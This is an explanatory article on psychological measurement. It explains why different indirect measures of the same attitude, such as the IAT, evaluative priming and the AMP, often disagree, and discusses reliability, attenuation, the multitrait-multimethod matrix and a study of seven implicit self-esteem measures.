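# Why different indirect measures of the same attitude often disagree

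## What indirect measures are and what it means for two of them to agree

In psychology, an attitude is a person's tendency to evaluate something, such as a racial group, a political party or the self, favourably or unfavourably. The oldest measures of attitudes are direct measures, or self-reports, in which people state the attitude themselves, for instance by marking how warm or cold they feel towards Democrats on a scale from 0 to 10. In an indirect measure, people do some other task, usually a fast sorting or rating task on a computer, and the researcher infers the attitude from their performance. When the same people take two indirect measures of the same attitude, their scores often correlate only weakly, and there is no settled explanation for this. Measurement noise is part of the reason, but the tasks may also measure different things.

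Interest in indirect measures grew out of two worries about self-reports, which Wittenbrink and Schwarz (2007) describe in their *Introduction* to a handbook on the subject. People may be unwilling to report an attitude accurately, or they may be unable to. There is fairly direct evidence that some are unwilling, since White participants admit to more dislike of African Americans when an experimenter has convinced them that a machine can detect their true attitude. But this deception helps only if people know their attitude and are hiding it. They may also hold attitudes that they are unaware of or would rather not admit to themselves. A task that doesn't require people to report their attitude would avoid both problems, provided that the attitude influences their performance on it.

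Much of the literature calls these measures "implicit", a word that has caused confusion. Psychologists borrowed it from memory research, where a person shows implicit memory when an earlier event they cannot recall improves their performance on a task. Fazio and Olson (2003), in *Implicit Measures in Social Cognition Research*, object that nothing in the current tasks guarantees that people are similarly unaware of their attitudes. Someone may score as disliking a group on an indirect test, know that they dislike it, and decline to say so on a questionnaire. Fazio and Olson therefore apply the distinction between implicit and explicit to the measure rather than the attitude, and prefer the terms "direct" and "indirect".

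Researchers also have an older disagreement about what an attitude is. Some think it is an evaluation stored in memory that comes to mind when the person meets the object, while others think people form their evaluations on the spot from whatever is accessible at the time. If the second view is right, two tasks that bring different things to mind could produce different scores even if both work properly.

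### Three tasks and how researchers score them

*Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* (Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz, 1998) introduced the best-known indirect measure, the Implicit Association Test (IAT), with a thought experiment. Suppose you must say "hello" to male faces and male names, and "goodbye" to female faces and female names. This is easy. If you must instead say "hello" to male faces and female names, and "goodbye" to female faces and male names, you will slow down, because you already associate faces and names of the same gender. How much you slow down measures the strength of that association.

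To measure an attitude, the researcher replaces one of the two distinctions with good and bad. In the first experiment of the 1998 paper, students used a left and a right key to sort flower names from insect names, then pleasant words from unpleasant ones. In the third step they did both tasks together, with one key for flowers and pleasant words and the other for insects and unpleasant words. The fourth step swapped the keys for flowers and insects, and the fifth combined the tasks again, so that insects now shared a key with pleasant words. Half of the students met the two pairings in the opposite order. Each word, such as "tulip", stayed on the screen until the student pressed a key, and the computer recorded the delay in milliseconds. The score is the average delay when insects share a key with pleasant words, minus the average delay when flowers do. Across 32 students it was about 167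 milliseconds, in favour of flowers.

The test procedure itself affects the score. Across this test and a parallel one that contrasted musical instruments with weapons, the effect averaged 223 milliseconds for students who did the easy pairing first and 129 for those who did it second. Slow responders also tend to get larger differences regardless of their attitude. For that reason, Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003), in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, proposed a revised score that adjusts the difference for the variability of each person's response times and adds a penalty for errors.

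In evaluative priming, which uses no shared keys, the researcher shows a picture or word, the prime, just before a word that the participant must judge as good or bad. If the prime calls up a negative evaluation, the participant should judge "disgusting" relatively quickly and "wonderful" relatively slowly. Fazio, Jackson and colleagues (1995) turned this into a measure of racial attitudes in *Variability in Automatic Activation as an Unobtrusive Measure of Racial Attitudes*. Their participants first judged 24 adjectives, each shown after a row of asterisks, which gave a baseline time for each adjective. Later, a photograph of a face replaced the asterisks. The face appeared for 315 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for 135 milliseconds and then the adjective. Participants believed the study was about word meaning and that they had to remember the faces for a later test.

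The researchers first calculated how much each face sped up the judgment of an adjective, which is called facilitation. They did this by subtracting the time taken after seeing the face from the baseline time. For each face, they then subtracted average facilitation on negative adjectives from average facilitation on positive ones. Finally, they compared the results for 12 Black faces with those for 12 matched White faces and converted the comparison into one number per person. Lower numbers indicate more negativity towards Black people.

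The third task, the Affect Misattribution Procedure (AMP), does not use response times. Keith Payne and colleagues introduced it in *An inkblot for attitudes* (2005). As with an inkblot, participants judge something that has no obvious meaning for them. *Why Do Implicit and Explicit Attitude Tests Diverge?* (Payne, Burkley and Stokes, 2008) used a version in which a Black face, a White face or a grey square appears for 100 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for 100 milliseconds, a Chinese pictograph for another 100, and then a pattern of visual noise. Participants rate the pictograph on a four-point scale from very unpleasant to very pleasant. They are warned that the photographs can influence their ratings and told to try to prevent this, so any influence that remains is presumably hard to control. The score is the average rating after White faces minus the average rating after Black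 faces. Among 75 undergraduates, those averages were 2.70 and 2.58, a small but statistically significant difference.

All three scores are differences between conditions. No single response reveals an attitude, because a person who takes 700 milliseconds to sort a word may just be slow, and a person who rates every pictograph as pleasant may just like pictographs. Bar-Anan and Nosek, in *A Comparative Investigation of Seven Indirect Attitude Measures*, treat this comparison as the feature that all indirect measures share. But the tasks rely on different assumptions to connect the difference to the attitude, and any of these assumptions could be wrong. The assumption behind the AMP is that people mistake their feeling about the face for a feeling about the pictograph. *The Affect Misattribution Procedure Revisited* offers a rival account, in which participants simplify the task to the question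 "is it pleasant, yes or no?" and take their answer from the prime. In three preregistered experiments, slight changes to the response options cancelled or reversed the effect, which is hard to reconcile with the original explanation.

### Correlation across persons

To find out whether two tests agree, researchers usually give both to the same people and compute a correlation coefficient, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means that the two sets of scores fall exactly on a rising straight line, so both tests rank people in the same order. A value of 0 means that the scores have no linear relation. To compute *r*, researchers express each score as a distance above or below that test's average, in units of the test's standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores spread). They then multiply each person's two distances together and average the products over everyone.

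Values of *r* between 0 and 1 are easy to overrate. Suppose that both tests have bell-shaped scores and that someone scores at the 84th percentile on the first, one standard deviation above average. The best prediction for their score on the second is then *r* standard deviations above average. The table gives that prediction as a percentile, the range that would contain the middle 80% of such people, and the chance that the two tests would rank two randomly chosen people in the same order.

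| *r* | Predicted percentile on the second test | Range for the middle eight in ten | Chance that both tests order a random pair alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| .2 | 58th | 15th to 93rd | 56% |
| .5 | 69th | 27th to 95th | 67% |
| .8 | 79th | 51st to 94th | 80% |

Guessing which of two people scores higher on the second test would be right half the time. At a correlation of .2, knowing their scores on the first test barely improves on guessing, although in a large sample the correlation may be highly statistically significant. At .5, the first test helps noticeably, but a prediction for one person can still be far off. Only at around .8 could a researcher treat a high scorer on one test as a probable high scorer on the other.

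### Reliability and attenuation

The first explanation to consider for a low correlation is that the tests may be noisy. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not random error. With a reliability of .70, something consistent accounts for 70% of the variation in people's scores, and chance, such as a lapse of attention on a few trials, accounts for the other 30%.

Researchers estimate reliability in two main ways. To measure internal consistency, they split the trials from one sitting into parts, score each part and check how well the scores agree. To measure retest reliability, they give the whole test again and correlate the two sets of scores. Bar-Anan and Nosek did both with thousands of visitors to a research website, for attitudes to race, politics and the self. Internal consistency averaged .88 for the IAT, .69 for the AMP and .57 for evaluative priming. The retest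 correlations were lower, at .45, .50 and .33 respectively, even though about half of the retests took place within an hour of the first test. These correlations are based on only about a hundred people per test and topic, so their exact values are uncertain.

Difference scores are especially prone to noise. Suppose the average response time in each half of a sorting task has a reliability of .90, and the two averages correlate at .80 because the same people tend to respond quickly in both halves. Subtracting one average from the other removes this general speed, which accounted for most of the reliable variation, but keeps the noise from both halves. If the two averages have the same spread, the reliability of the difference is (.90 − .80) / (1 − .80) = .50.

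Noise in either test lowers the correlation between them. Psychologists call this attenuation, and a simple formula describes it:

observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

The true *r* here is the correlation that error-free versions of the two tests would have. Random errors in one test are unrelated to the errors in the other, so they do not make the two sets of scores rise and fall together. But they widen the spread of each set, which lowers the observed correlation because a correlation is the shared movement divided by the two spreads. Similarly, Greenwald and colleagues note in their 2003 paper that heights read to the nearest half inch will correlate better with weight than heights read to the nearest half foot.

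Suppose two tests have a true correlation of .60 and reliabilities of .80 and .50. The square root of .80 × .50 is about .63, so a researcher should expect to observe a correlation of .60 × .63, or about .38. Someone who had observed .38 could divide it by .63 to recover the true correlation of .60. Even if the true correlation were 1, the expected observed correlation would be only about .63.

Correcting an observed correlation for unreliability is only as accurate as the reliability estimates used. With the internal consistencies from Bar-Anan and Nosek, the highest correlation to expect between the IAT and evaluative priming is about .71. With their retest correlations, it is about .39. An observed correlation of .25 would thus correct to .35 in the first case and .65 in the second, which would lead to very different conclusions about whether the tasks measure the same thing. Which figure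 is right depends partly on whether a shift in someone's score between two sittings counts as error. Researchers who think attitudes are stored and stable would mostly count it as error, while those who think people construct attitudes on the spot would accept that some of the shift may be real.

A more elaborate correction uses a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that a statistical model estimates from what several observed scores share. If three parts of an IAT vary together across people, for example, the model attributes that shared variation to the latent variable and treats the rest of each score as error. As Payne and colleagues point out, this removes random error but not systematic differences between methods. To detect those differences, researchers need to measure several traits with several methods, as in the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

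### Agreement in averages and agreement in rankings

Two tests can also agree on a group's average preference but disagree on how its members rank. Adding 50 milliseconds to everyone's score on one test raises the group's average preference on that test, but each person keeps the same rank and the correlation between the tests doesn't change. Either the average or the correlation can therefore be high when the other is low.

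In Bar-Anan and Nosek's data on self-esteem, for example, people on average favoured the self over others on both the IAT and evaluative priming. The average preference was 1.31 standard deviations on the IAT and 0.43 on evaluative priming, yet the two sets of scores correlated at .00. We therefore can't tell from a positive average on both tests whether people who scored high on one also scored high on the other.

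The reverse also happens. In the same study, the average IAT score for race favoured White people and the average AMP score favoured Black people, but individuals' scores on the two tests had a modest positive correlation. Bar-Anan and Nosek suggest that the AMP picked up reactions to the specific people in the photographs, who came from professional basketball. Participants who rated those people openly also preferred the Black people among them.

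A strong average preference may weaken the correlation between two measures. Almost everyone likes flowers better than insects, so people's real preferences vary little, and noise accounts for more of the variation in their scores. Greenwald and colleagues mentioned this in 1998 as one possible reason why their flower and insect IAT correlated weakly with questionnaires. Racial attitudes vary more. The White students in Fazio and colleagues' study were negative towards Black people on average, but their scores varied widely, and some were similar to those of the Black students in the study.

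Two tests can also correlate only because the sample mixes groups. Suppose both tests give Black respondents higher scores than White respondents but have nothing else in common. Their scores will correlate in a sample that contains both groups, even though neither test would help predict the other within either group. Fazio and colleagues computed their correlations among the White students only, so a gap between groups could not affect the results.

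## The multitrait-multimethod matrix and how to read it

A correlation between two tests can be misleadingly high as well as misleadingly low. Suppose the same people take one IAT about racial groups and another about political parties, and their scores correlate. The two attitudes may be related, but the scores may also correlate because both tests use the same sorting procedure, in which slow responders tend to get larger differences in response time whatever their attitudes. A single correlation can't separate these explanations. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed that researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods and put all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod (MTMM) matrix. A trait here is any lasting characteristic that differs between people, including an attitude.

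### Why agreement should come from different methods

Campbell and Fiske call every test a trait-method unit. Some of its features represent the trait, such as the statements about fathers in a questionnaire on attitudes toward fathers. Others, such as the choice between "agree" and "disagree", belong to the method and could appear in a test of almost anything. People respond consistently to both. Someone who tends to agree with any statement will score higher on every questionnaire that counts agreement, and probably again next month. Differences in scores that come from the method are called method variance. Because they are consistent, they raise a test's reliability, so a reliable test may still be a poor measure of the trait.

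Method variance can be very large. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike found that ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated at .63 with ratings of their voice quality, which seemed unreasonably high. He attributed this to a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of someone colours every specific judgment. Behavioural measures of animals can have the same problem. In a 1937 study of rats, hunger and thirst correlated at .87 when both were measured with an activity wheel. The reliabilities were .83 for hunger and .92 for thirst, so the correlation corrected for unreliability is almost exactly 1, and the wheel scores barely distinguished the two drives.

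Campbell and Fiske therefore separate reliability from convergent validity by how similar the methods are. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and convergent validity is agreement between attempts that use methods as different as possible. Most comparisons fall somewhere in between. Two IATs that differ only in their word lists are near the reliability end, while an IAT and an interview are much closer to the validity end.

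The physicist Percy Bridgman held in 1927 that, strictly speaking, two sets of measuring operations define two concepts. On that view, a disagreement between the IAT and evaluative priming needs no explanation, because the two don't measure the same attitude. Maul (2013), in *Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement*, points out that an alcohol thermometer and a mercury thermometer then couldn't measure the same property either. Campbell and Fiske reject Bridgman's rule but, given the state of psychology, ask only for some convergence between two distinct procedures.

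A test can also fail by correlating too highly with tests of other traits. Anyone who proposes a new trait claims that it differs from known traits, and evidence for that difference is called discriminant validity. The George Washington Social Intelligence Test is the classic example of this failure. In 1936 R. L. Thorndike compared its subtests with those of a mental alertness test, and Campbell and Fiske selected three from each, covering memory, comprehension and vocabulary. The social intelligence subtests correlated with one another at .30, .23 and .31. Their correlations with mental alertness subtests in a different area averaged .33. There was no reason in these scores to think that social intelligence was a separate ability.

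### The regions of the matrix and the four criteria

Campbell and Fiske explain the matrix with invented numbers for three traits (A, B and C) and three methods. The table shows the part for the first two methods, with reliabilities in parentheses.

| | A, method 1 | B, method 1 | C, method 1 | A, method 2 | B, method 2 | C, method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, method 1 | (.89) | | | | | |
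| B, method 1 | .51 | (.89) | | | | |
| C, method 1 | .38 | .37 | (.76) | | | |
| A, method 2 | **.57** | .22 | .09 | (.93) | | |
| B, method 2 | .22 | **.57** | .10 | .68 | (.94) | |
| C, method 2 | .11 | .11 | **.46** | .59 | .58 | (.84) |

The bold values form the validity diagonal, which contains the correlations between measures of the same trait by different methods. The values .51, .38 and .37 are correlations between different traits measured by method 1, and .68, .59 and .58 are the same for method 2. The six values around the validity diagonal, from .09 to .22, are correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method.

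Four criteria apply to these regions. The first concerns convergent validity and the others discriminant validity.

1. Correlations on the validity diagonal should be significantly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. Here they are .57, .57 and .46.
2. Each of them should exceed the correlations in its row and column between tests that share neither trait nor method. For trait A, .57 easily exceeds .22, .09, .22 and .11.
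3. A test should correlate more highly with a different method's measure of the same trait than with its own method's measures of other traits. The method 1 test of A passes, since .57 is above .51 and .38. The method 2 test of A fails, since .57 is below .68 and .59.
4. The traits should show the same pattern of correlations throughout the matrix. A and B are the most closely related pair within method 1, within method 2 and across the methods.

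The method 1 test of A correlates .51 with the method 1 test of B and .22 with the method 2 test of B. Both correlations involve the same two traits, so the traits can't account for the difference. If the tests are about equally reliable, the gap of .29 indicates method variance.

Published tests often fail the second criterion, although it may seem too obvious to need stating. In one study of leadership, officers and their subordinates both rated the officers' behaviour. Only one of 11 variables met the criterion, with a correlation of .29 between the two sources. Meeting all four criteria shows only that a test's trait differs from the other traits in the matrix. For example, Campbell and Fiske say that a researcher could probably distinguish social poise from aesthetic interests, but should also distinguish it from leadership.

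### Attitudes toward fathers, bosses and peers

One of their real examples is a 1957 study in which Burwen and Campbell asked whether people have a general attitude toward authority that covers both their father and their boss. They measured 57 people's attitudes toward fathers, bosses and peers with methods that included an interview and a checklist of descriptive traits. Dashes mark reliabilities omitted from the matrix.

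| | Father, interview | Boss, interview | Peer, interview | Father, check-list | Boss, check-list | Peer, check-list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Father, interview | (–) | | | | | |
| Boss, interview | .64 | (–) | | | | |
| Peer, interview | .65 | .76 | (–) | | | |
| Father, check-list | **.40** | .08 | .09 | (.24) | | |
| Boss, check-list | .19 | **−.10** | −.03 | .23 | (.34) | |
| Peer, check-list | .27 | .11 | **.23** | .21 | .45 | (.55) |

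A researcher who had used only the interview and asked only about fathers and bosses could have taken the correlation of .64 as good evidence for a general attitude toward authority. But peers have no special authority, and attitudes toward them correlate with the other two at .65 and .76. The interview data seem more likely to reflect a single favourable or unfavourable attitude toward people in general.

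But if people had such an attitude, it should appear whichever method measures it. Those who spoke warmly of their boss in the interview should also have described their boss favourably on the check-list, but the correlation between the two is −.10. Correlations between different attitudes average .68 within the interview and .12 across the two methods. Most of what the interview scores have in common is therefore specific to the interview. Perhaps some people were reluctant to criticise anyone aloud, or whoever scored the interviews formed one impression of each person and scored every attitude accordingly, but we can't tell which from the correlations.

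The three attitudes differ in how well they meet the criteria. The second criterion compares each same-attitude correlation with four others. For fathers, the same-attitude correlation of .40 exceeds all four. For peers, .23 exceeds all but one (.27). For bosses, −.10 is below all four. Campbell and Fiske say that a result like this could mean that one method has failed, both have, or there is no single attitude to measure. None of the three attitudes meets the third criterion for the interview.

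Random error may explain part of this pattern, because the check-list reliabilities are very low. Even if the interview contained no random error, the highest correlation to expect for fathers would be √.24, or about .49, so the observed .40 is close to the maximum. For bosses the maximum would be about .58, but unreliability can't explain why the correlation is negative. Correcting the correlations within the check-list for unreliability raises them from .23, .21 and .45 to about .81, .58 and 1.04. A correlation above 1 is impossible, so the reliability estimates must be rough. Still, the check-list scores may also have a good deal in common, though apparently not the same thing that the interview scores share.

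The sample is also small, at 57 people. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of .40 runs from about .16 to .60, and for .23 it runs from −.03 to .46, so the difference between .27 and .23 for peers means very little. The interview's correlation of .64 between attitudes toward fathers and bosses is more secure. Its interval runs from .46 to .77, above the intervals for both cross-method correlations between those attitudes.

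Campbell and Fiske found strong method variance in most of the matrices they collected. The best results came from 124 first-year students of clinical psychology, who rated themselves and the teammates they had lived with for six days. Self-ratings of assertiveness correlated at .46 with teammates' ratings of assertiveness, which was among the highest values for any trait. But they correlated slightly more highly, at .48, with teammates' ratings of talkativeness.

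### Splitting a score into trait, method and error

Early critics objected that the four criteria gave no measure of how far a test met them. Many researchers turned to a factor model, which estimates latent variables for the traits and the methods and treats each score as a sum:

score = (trait loading × trait) + (method loading × method) + error

A loading is the weight that a trait or method has in a score. If every variable has a standard deviation of 1 and the three parts of the score (trait, method and remainder) are unrelated, each squared loading is the share of the score's variance that the trait or method accounts for. In *Methodology Review*, Schmitt and Stults work through a study of the emotional, behavioural and cognitive components of an attitude. One score had a trait loading of .71 and a method loading of .17, so the trait accounted for about 50% of its variance and the method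 for 3%. The remainder was random error or something specific to that score. The model also splits correlations. It predicted a correlation of .66 between this score and a different method's measure of the same component, with .65 coming from the trait and .01 from the methods. The observed correlation was .58.

Simple arithmetic gives rough estimates for the invented matrix. Suppose that methods 1 and 2 are unrelated and that each trait has the same loading in both. The correlation of .57 between the two tests of A is then the square of the trait loading, so the trait accounts for 57% of the variance in each test. If A and B also have equal method loadings, the gap of .29 within method 1 means that the method accounts for 29%. That leaves 14% for error, close to the 11% implied by a reliability of .89. For method 2, however, the gap is .68 − .22 = .46, so trait and method together would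 account for 103% of the variance. This is impossible, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong.

Computer programs estimate the loadings separately, without these assumptions, but they often produce equally impossible answers. With three traits and three methods, the program has to estimate six latent variables from nine scores. In the most general version that Schmitt and Stults describe, it estimates 42 unknowns from 45 observed variances and correlations. Researchers usually assume that traits and methods are unrelated, which removes nine unknowns. But every score still depends on both a trait and a method, and very different ways of dividing its variance between them may fit the data about equally well. The program may then fail to converge on an answer, or it may return a negative error variance.

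To see how often this happens, Marsh and Bailey, in *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data*, fitted the model to 255 matrices from a survey of American schoolboys and 180 matrices of simulated data. They obtained a proper solution for only 24% of the real matrices and 22% of the simulated ones. The model almost always failed on small matrices from small samples. An alternative model has no latent variables for methods and instead allows the unexplained parts of scores from the same method to correlate. This makes it much more stable, and it gave proper solutions for 99% of the real matrices and 96% of the simulated ones. But it assumes that different methods have nothing in common and, as Maul notes, it doesn't explain why scores from one method go together.

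Some failures may come from choosing the wrong model for the design. In *Collapsing factors in multitrait-multimethod models*, Geiser, Bishop and Lockhart (2015) distinguish interchangeable methods, such as raters picked at random from a larger group, from structurally different ones, and argue that each type needs its own model. The IAT and evaluative priming are structurally different because they were not drawn at random from a pool of similar tasks.

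It may also be wrong to treat a score as a sum. Schmitt and Stults describe evidence from Campbell and O'Connell that a shared method raises the correlation between two traits more when the traits are more closely related, and leaves unrelated traits uncorrelated. If so, the method multiplies the correlation between traits instead of adding to it, and the gap of .29 between A and B would not apply to another pair of traits.

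### Testing the criteria without method factors

Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, observe that the factor model often fails even on simulated data built to fit it. They propose keeping Campbell and Fiske's criteria but applying them to better correlations. The researcher first obtains several scores, preferably three or more, for each combination of trait and method. A statistical model then estimates one latent variable per combination, and the correlations among these variables make up the matrix. Random error no longer lowers the correlations, and this model rarely has trouble reaching a solution because it doesn't try to separate trait from method. Finally, the researcher tests each criterion by calculating the difference between the relevant correlations, or between their averages, and the standard error of that difference.

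Their example uses data from 18,047 eighth-grade students in Australia, Hong Kong, Slovenia and the United States. It covers achievement and four kinds of motivation or self-belief in five subjects, which gives 25 latent variables and 300 correlations. Students' beliefs about their ability in maths correlated at .51 with their beliefs about their ability in physics, at .35 with extrinsic motivation in maths (wanting to do well for some further benefit) and at .20 with extrinsic motivation in physics. The first correlation exceeded the second by .16 (standard error .015) and the third by .31 (standard error .012), so this comparison met both discriminant criteria.

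Across the whole matrix, the correlations met the third criterion only narrowly. Correlations for the same trait in different subjects averaged .43, while those for different traits in the same subject averaged .39. Correlations that shared neither trait nor subject averaged .15.

This example uses school subjects in place of methods, so it doesn't test whether different measuring procedures agree. Most of the scores come from similarly worded questionnaire items. Achievement and aspirations also had only one indicator per subject, which Marsh and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. With indirect measures, each latent variable would still combine an attitude with a procedure. The researcher would still have to infer the method variance from the pattern of correlations, though the correlations would be more accurate. Marsh and colleagues recommend a sample of more than 200 people, far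 more than the 57 in the study of fathers and bosses.

### What can distort the pattern

The matrix is easiest to interpret when the methods have nothing in common, which is rare. When two methods share features, every correlation between them rises, including the same-trait correlations on the validity diagonal. A same-trait correlation of .50 is therefore much stronger evidence of validity when the surrounding different-trait correlations are near zero than when they are .45.

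Campbell and Fiske discuss a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that came in a verbal and a pictorial form. Scores on the two forms correlated at .61 for mechanical facts and .51 for electrical facts. But scores for mechanical facts on one form also correlated with scores for electrical facts on the other, at .49 and .45. This may be because people with experience in industrial workshops know more about both subjects, or because both forms used multiple-choice questions and the same type of answer sheet, which might favor people who are good at such tests. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need methods that differ more and traits that are less closely related. Similarly, two indirect measures that both rely on response times might correlate partly because they share a method.

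What counts as a method also depends on the purpose of the test. A tendency to agree with any statement is a nuisance when measuring attitudes but could be the trait of interest in a study of conformity. Maul points out that the "method" part of the factor model varies from person to person, so it too represents some characteristic of people. In a set of oral examinations, that characteristic might be skill at speaking.

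Campbell and Fiske demonstrate this by rearranging the social intelligence data. They treat memory, comprehension and vocabulary as the traits, and social and abstract content as two methods of measuring them. The correlations don't change, but those that previously related different traits measured by the same method now form the validity diagonal. Under this arrangement, comprehension (.48) and vocabulary (.47) show some validity, and memory (.31) does not. Marsh and colleagues find the same in their student data, where the difference of .16 that supports treating belief in one's ability as a distinct trait is equally strong evidence against treating maths as a distinct domain.

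Low reliability can be mistaken for method variance. Suppose two traits have a true correlation of .50 and there is no method variance. If two tests by the same method each have a reliability of .90, the expected correlation between them is .45. If a second method measures one of the traits with a reliability of only .40, the expected cross-method correlation is .50 × √(.90 × .40), or .30. A researcher who ignored reliability would wrongly attribute the gap of .15 to method variance. This risk is serious with indirect measures because their reliabilities differ widely.

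When people in a sample hardly differ on a trait, such as the preference for flowers over insects, every correlation involving that trait is weaker, which can have a similar effect. The matrix is hardest to interpret when the sample varies much less on some traits than on others, since a trait may then appear to fail the criteria only because of who took the tests.

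## Implicit self-esteem: seven measures that did not correlate

Campbell and Fiske's first criterion is that different methods of measuring the same trait should correlate clearly above zero, so testing it requires only one trait. *Stalking the Perfect Measure of Implicit Self-Esteem* (Bosson, Swann and Pennebaker, 2000) applied this test to self-esteem, a person's attitude toward the self. Psychologists had by then built several tasks to measure "implicit self-esteem", an automatic and supposedly nonconscious evaluation of the self. Bosson and colleagues asked whether scores on these tasks agreed with one another, and left open whether any of the tasks measured something nonconscious.

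The researchers tested 84 students in two sessions about a month apart, and dropped one who did not follow the instructions. Each student took seven implicit measures and four questionnaires, and about half did the questionnaires first.

### The seven tasks

One task was an IAT in which students sorted pleasant and unpleasant words together with words they had chosen themselves, such as the name of their home city. Two others were forms of evaluative priming. In the first, the word "me" appeared for 200 milliseconds before the word "good" or "bad", which the student had to identify. In the second, subliminal version, "me" or "myself" appeared for 17 milliseconds, too briefly to notice, before words such as "winner" or "loser".

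Two more tasks rely on people's liking for anything connected with themselves. According to *What's Really in a Name-Letter Effect?* (Hoorens, 2015), the psychologist Jozef Nuttin got the idea while driving, when he noticed that some licence plates that gave him a pleasant feeling contained letters from his name. Bosson and colleagues had students rate how much they liked each letter of the alphabet and each number from 0 to 35. The initials score is a student's rating of their own initials minus the sample's average rating of those letters. The birthday score is calculated the same way, using the day of the month on which the student was born.

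The researchers devised the sixth task themselves, basing it on the Stroop effect, in which the meaning of a text interferes with naming its colour. Statements such as "I AM GREAT" and "I'M NO GOOD" appeared in red, blue or green, and students pressed a key for the colour. People tend to respond more slowly when the text makes them anxious, so students with low self-esteem should slow down on the negative statements. A high score therefore indicates low self-esteem.

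In the last task, the Implicit Self-Evaluation Survey, students rated their agreement with a statement about themselves and then completed a word fragment such as "_ATE" in three ways. The score is higher if pleasant words come to mind earlier than unpleasant ones such as "hate".

The questionnaires were the ten-item Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale, separate scales for self-liking and self-competence, and a form on which students compared themselves with their peers in five areas, including intellect and looks.

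### The correlations and the part that noise played

The table gives the correlations among the seven implicit measures, with retest correlations in parentheses.

| | IAT | Visible prime | Subliminal prime | Stroop | Word fragments | Initials | Birthday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAT | (.69) | | | | | | |
| Visible prime | −.14 | (.08) | | | | | |
| Subliminal prime | −.10 | .08 | (.28) | | | | |
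| Stroop | .04 | .15 | −.10 | (−.05) | | | |
| Word fragments | −.07 | .12 | .05 | −.03 | (.38) | | |
| Initials | −.06 | −.03 | .08 | −.08 | −.02 | (.63) | |
| Birthday | −.11 | .21 | −.05 | .08 | .08 | **.23** | (.53) |

Only the correlation of .23 between the initials and birthday tasks was statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one such result among 21 correlations. Those two tasks also share a procedure. When the Stroop scores are reversed so that a higher score means higher self-esteem on every task, the average correlation is about .01, and all six of the IAT's correlations with the other tasks are slightly negative.

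The four questionnaires correlated with one another at .45 to .85, but comparing them with the implicit measures on this basis is somewhat generous to the questionnaires. All four ask students to describe themselves, and two are halves of the same questionnaire, so their agreement is closer to what Campbell and Fiske call reliability than to convergent validity. A student who wanted to make a good impression could also do so on all four. Bosson and colleagues considered this explanation, but pointed out that it would lead us to expect weaker agreement among the implicit measures rather than no agreement.

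Noise explains much of the failure to correlate. Internal consistency was −.16 for the visible-prime task and −.38 for the Stroop task. Values below zero mean that the trials had nothing consistent in common, and the retest correlations for both tasks were also near zero. The visible-prime score came from just four responses per session, two to "good" and two to "bad" after the word "me". Scores this noisy can't be expected to correlate with anything, so the 11 correlations that involve either task provide very little information about implicit self-esteem. The subliminal task (.49) and the word fragments (.59 for pleasant words and .53 for unpleasant ones) were more internally consistent, but neither gave stable scores over a month.

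The IAT's internal consistency was .88, about the same as the Rosenberg scale's .87, so random error in the IAT cannot by itself explain why it failed to converge with the other measures. The initials task was less consistent (students' scores for their two initials correlated at .57), but it was fairly stable over the month. Given the retest figures, the two tasks should have correlated at about .66 if they measured the same lasting attitude, but the observed correlation was −.06.

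### Predicting other signs of self-esteem

Two measures could disagree because only one of them is valid. To look for a valid one, Bosson and colleagues tested how well each measure predicted three criteria. Students chose whether they would rather have a friend answer flattering or unflattering questions about them. They interpreted ambiguous remarks, such as "Is this how you want it?", as friendly or hostile. They also wrote for 20 minutes about their deepest thoughts and feelings about themselves, and six raters judged from the essays how the writers felt about themselves.

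The questionnaires correlated with the raters' judgments at .32 to .55. The IAT correlated with those judgments at .18 to .25, and no other implicit measure correlated significantly with them. The preference for flattering questions correlated with initials scores at .23 and with birthday scores at .26, and friendly interpretations correlated with initials scores at .22. In all, six of the 42 correlations between implicit measures and criteria were significant. The criteria may have favoured the questionnaires, since two of them were self-reports and the essays were close to self-reports.

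The order of the tasks also mattered. When students did the questionnaires first, their implicit scores correlated with the criteria at .15 on average, compared with −.03 when they did the implicit tasks first. Correlations between implicit measures and questionnaires differed similarly, at .14 and .00. Answering questions about self-esteem may have brought the attitude to mind or made students respond more deliberately on the later tasks. Other researchers had not found this order effect, so it may not be general.

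### What a sample of 83 can show

With 83 people, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of zero runs from about −.22 to .22. For the IAT and the initials task, it runs from about −.28 to .16. The study is therefore good evidence against a correlation of .50 or more between reasonably reliable tasks, roughly the size we would hope for from two measures of the same trait. But it can't distinguish tasks that have nothing in common from tasks that overlap slightly. If the true correlation were .20, a study of this size would fail to find a significant result more than half the time.

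Later studies used more people and better tasks. Rudolph, Schröder-Abé and colleagues, in *Through a Glass, Less Darkly?*, suspected that the IAT's comparison category was part of the problem. A person can get a high score on a self-esteem IAT by thinking well of themselves or by thinking badly of others. The single-category IAT drops the category for others. In a study of 60 students, the single-category IAT had an internal consistency of .88 and the ordinary IAT .80, but the two correlated at only .09.

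Rudolph and colleagues found more agreement between an IAT and a go/no-go association task, both taken by 195 students. In the go/no-go task, people have 750 milliseconds to press a key if a word fits either of two categories, such as "me" and "nice", and otherwise do nothing. The score depends on accuracy rather than speed. With one scoring method, the two tests correlated at .11. The correlation rose to .27 when the researchers used the revised IAT score, made both tests compare the self with others, and estimated latent variables to remove random error. Even then, the tests shared only about 7% of their variance.

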